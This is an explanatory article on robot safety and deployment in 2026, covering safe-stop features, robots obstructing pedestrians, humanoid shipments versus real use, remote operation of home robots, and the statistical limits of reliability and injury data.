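Google DeepMind (2026) describes its large model Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July, as able to bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close and to ask for human help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is useful as an extra layer of safety, but a successful demonstration does not show a failure rate as low as one in a million hours. Humanoids are also harder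 to stop safely, because cutting the power to a machine that balances on two legs makes it fall over, possibly onto the person.

Pavement robots are slow, so they can easily be cautious. At 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within about 0.7 metres. A more common failure is getting in people's way. In 2019 a student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair reported that a delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp had kept her from getting off the road. A collision check would not have detected the problem, because the robot was standing still, and the robot needed to understand what the ramp was for to know that it should move aside.

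The best result from a physical robot in a dense crowd is still from Trautman's dining hall experiment. General models haven't yet produced a comparable gain. In *SocialNav-SUB*, even the best one did slightly worse than simple rules.

### What is in service in late 2026

Most robots in regular use operate in settings with little ambiguity. Robot floor cleaners don't grasp objects. Many warehouse robots carry shelves through areas that people stay out of, and follow markers instead of interpreting a scene.

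Large models are starting to spread in robotics. According to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub, Amazon runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots. The site also cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and public venues. Robots there can do tasks such as greeting visitors, which is much easier than clearing a table.

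Shipments also overstate how many humanoids do useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, thinks that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records, had three robots at its main customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Larger orders depend on results. The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

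In homes, people still do much of the work remotely. According to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes capable hands with a sense of touch and concludes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. A laundry service that uses Physical Intelligence's models folds clothes for paying customers in laundromats and homes. Remote specialists step in when needed, which the service reports is now less often.

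Remote control of this kind goes further than Waymo's remote assistance. If a person is moving the robot's arms, a clean kitchen is not evidence that the model can interpret the scene. To understand a success rate from a home, readers need to know what share of the movements the model produced.

### Why there is no public record like Waymo's

Under American law, the operator of a driverless car has to report crashes to NHTSA, and police, passengers and passers-by see many of the car's mistakes. Warehouse robots fall under workplace rules, which require employers to report deaths and serious injuries but not dropped boxes or near misses. The maker of a home robot has to report dangerous defects, but not minor accidents such as a broken glass.

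Even with full reporting, the numbers would be hard to use. Miles are a fair measure of how much a car has done, but hours are a poor measure of a household robot's work, because an hour of folding towels isn't comparable to an hour of carrying hot soup. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody records how often people break things at home.

Shared testing could provide some of the missing evidence about reliability. *RoboColosseum* (2026) connects more than 100 robots in five countries to test different models on the same tasks, and calls reliability in real conditions a "fundamental challenge". *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each model 10 trials on real robots for each of 18 tasks, and compares the results with those of people who have over 1,500 hours of practice at remote control. By the rule of three, a model that succeeded in all 180 trials could still have a failure rate of 1.7 per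 cent. At that rate, a robot that handled 100 objects a day could drop one or two of them daily.

Injuries are rarer than drops, so measuring their rate takes far more operating hours. Agility has about three humanoids at its main customer. If three robots each worked 2,000 hours in a year, 6,000 in total, and injured nobody, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the injury rate was below one per 2,000 hours, or one per robot per year.
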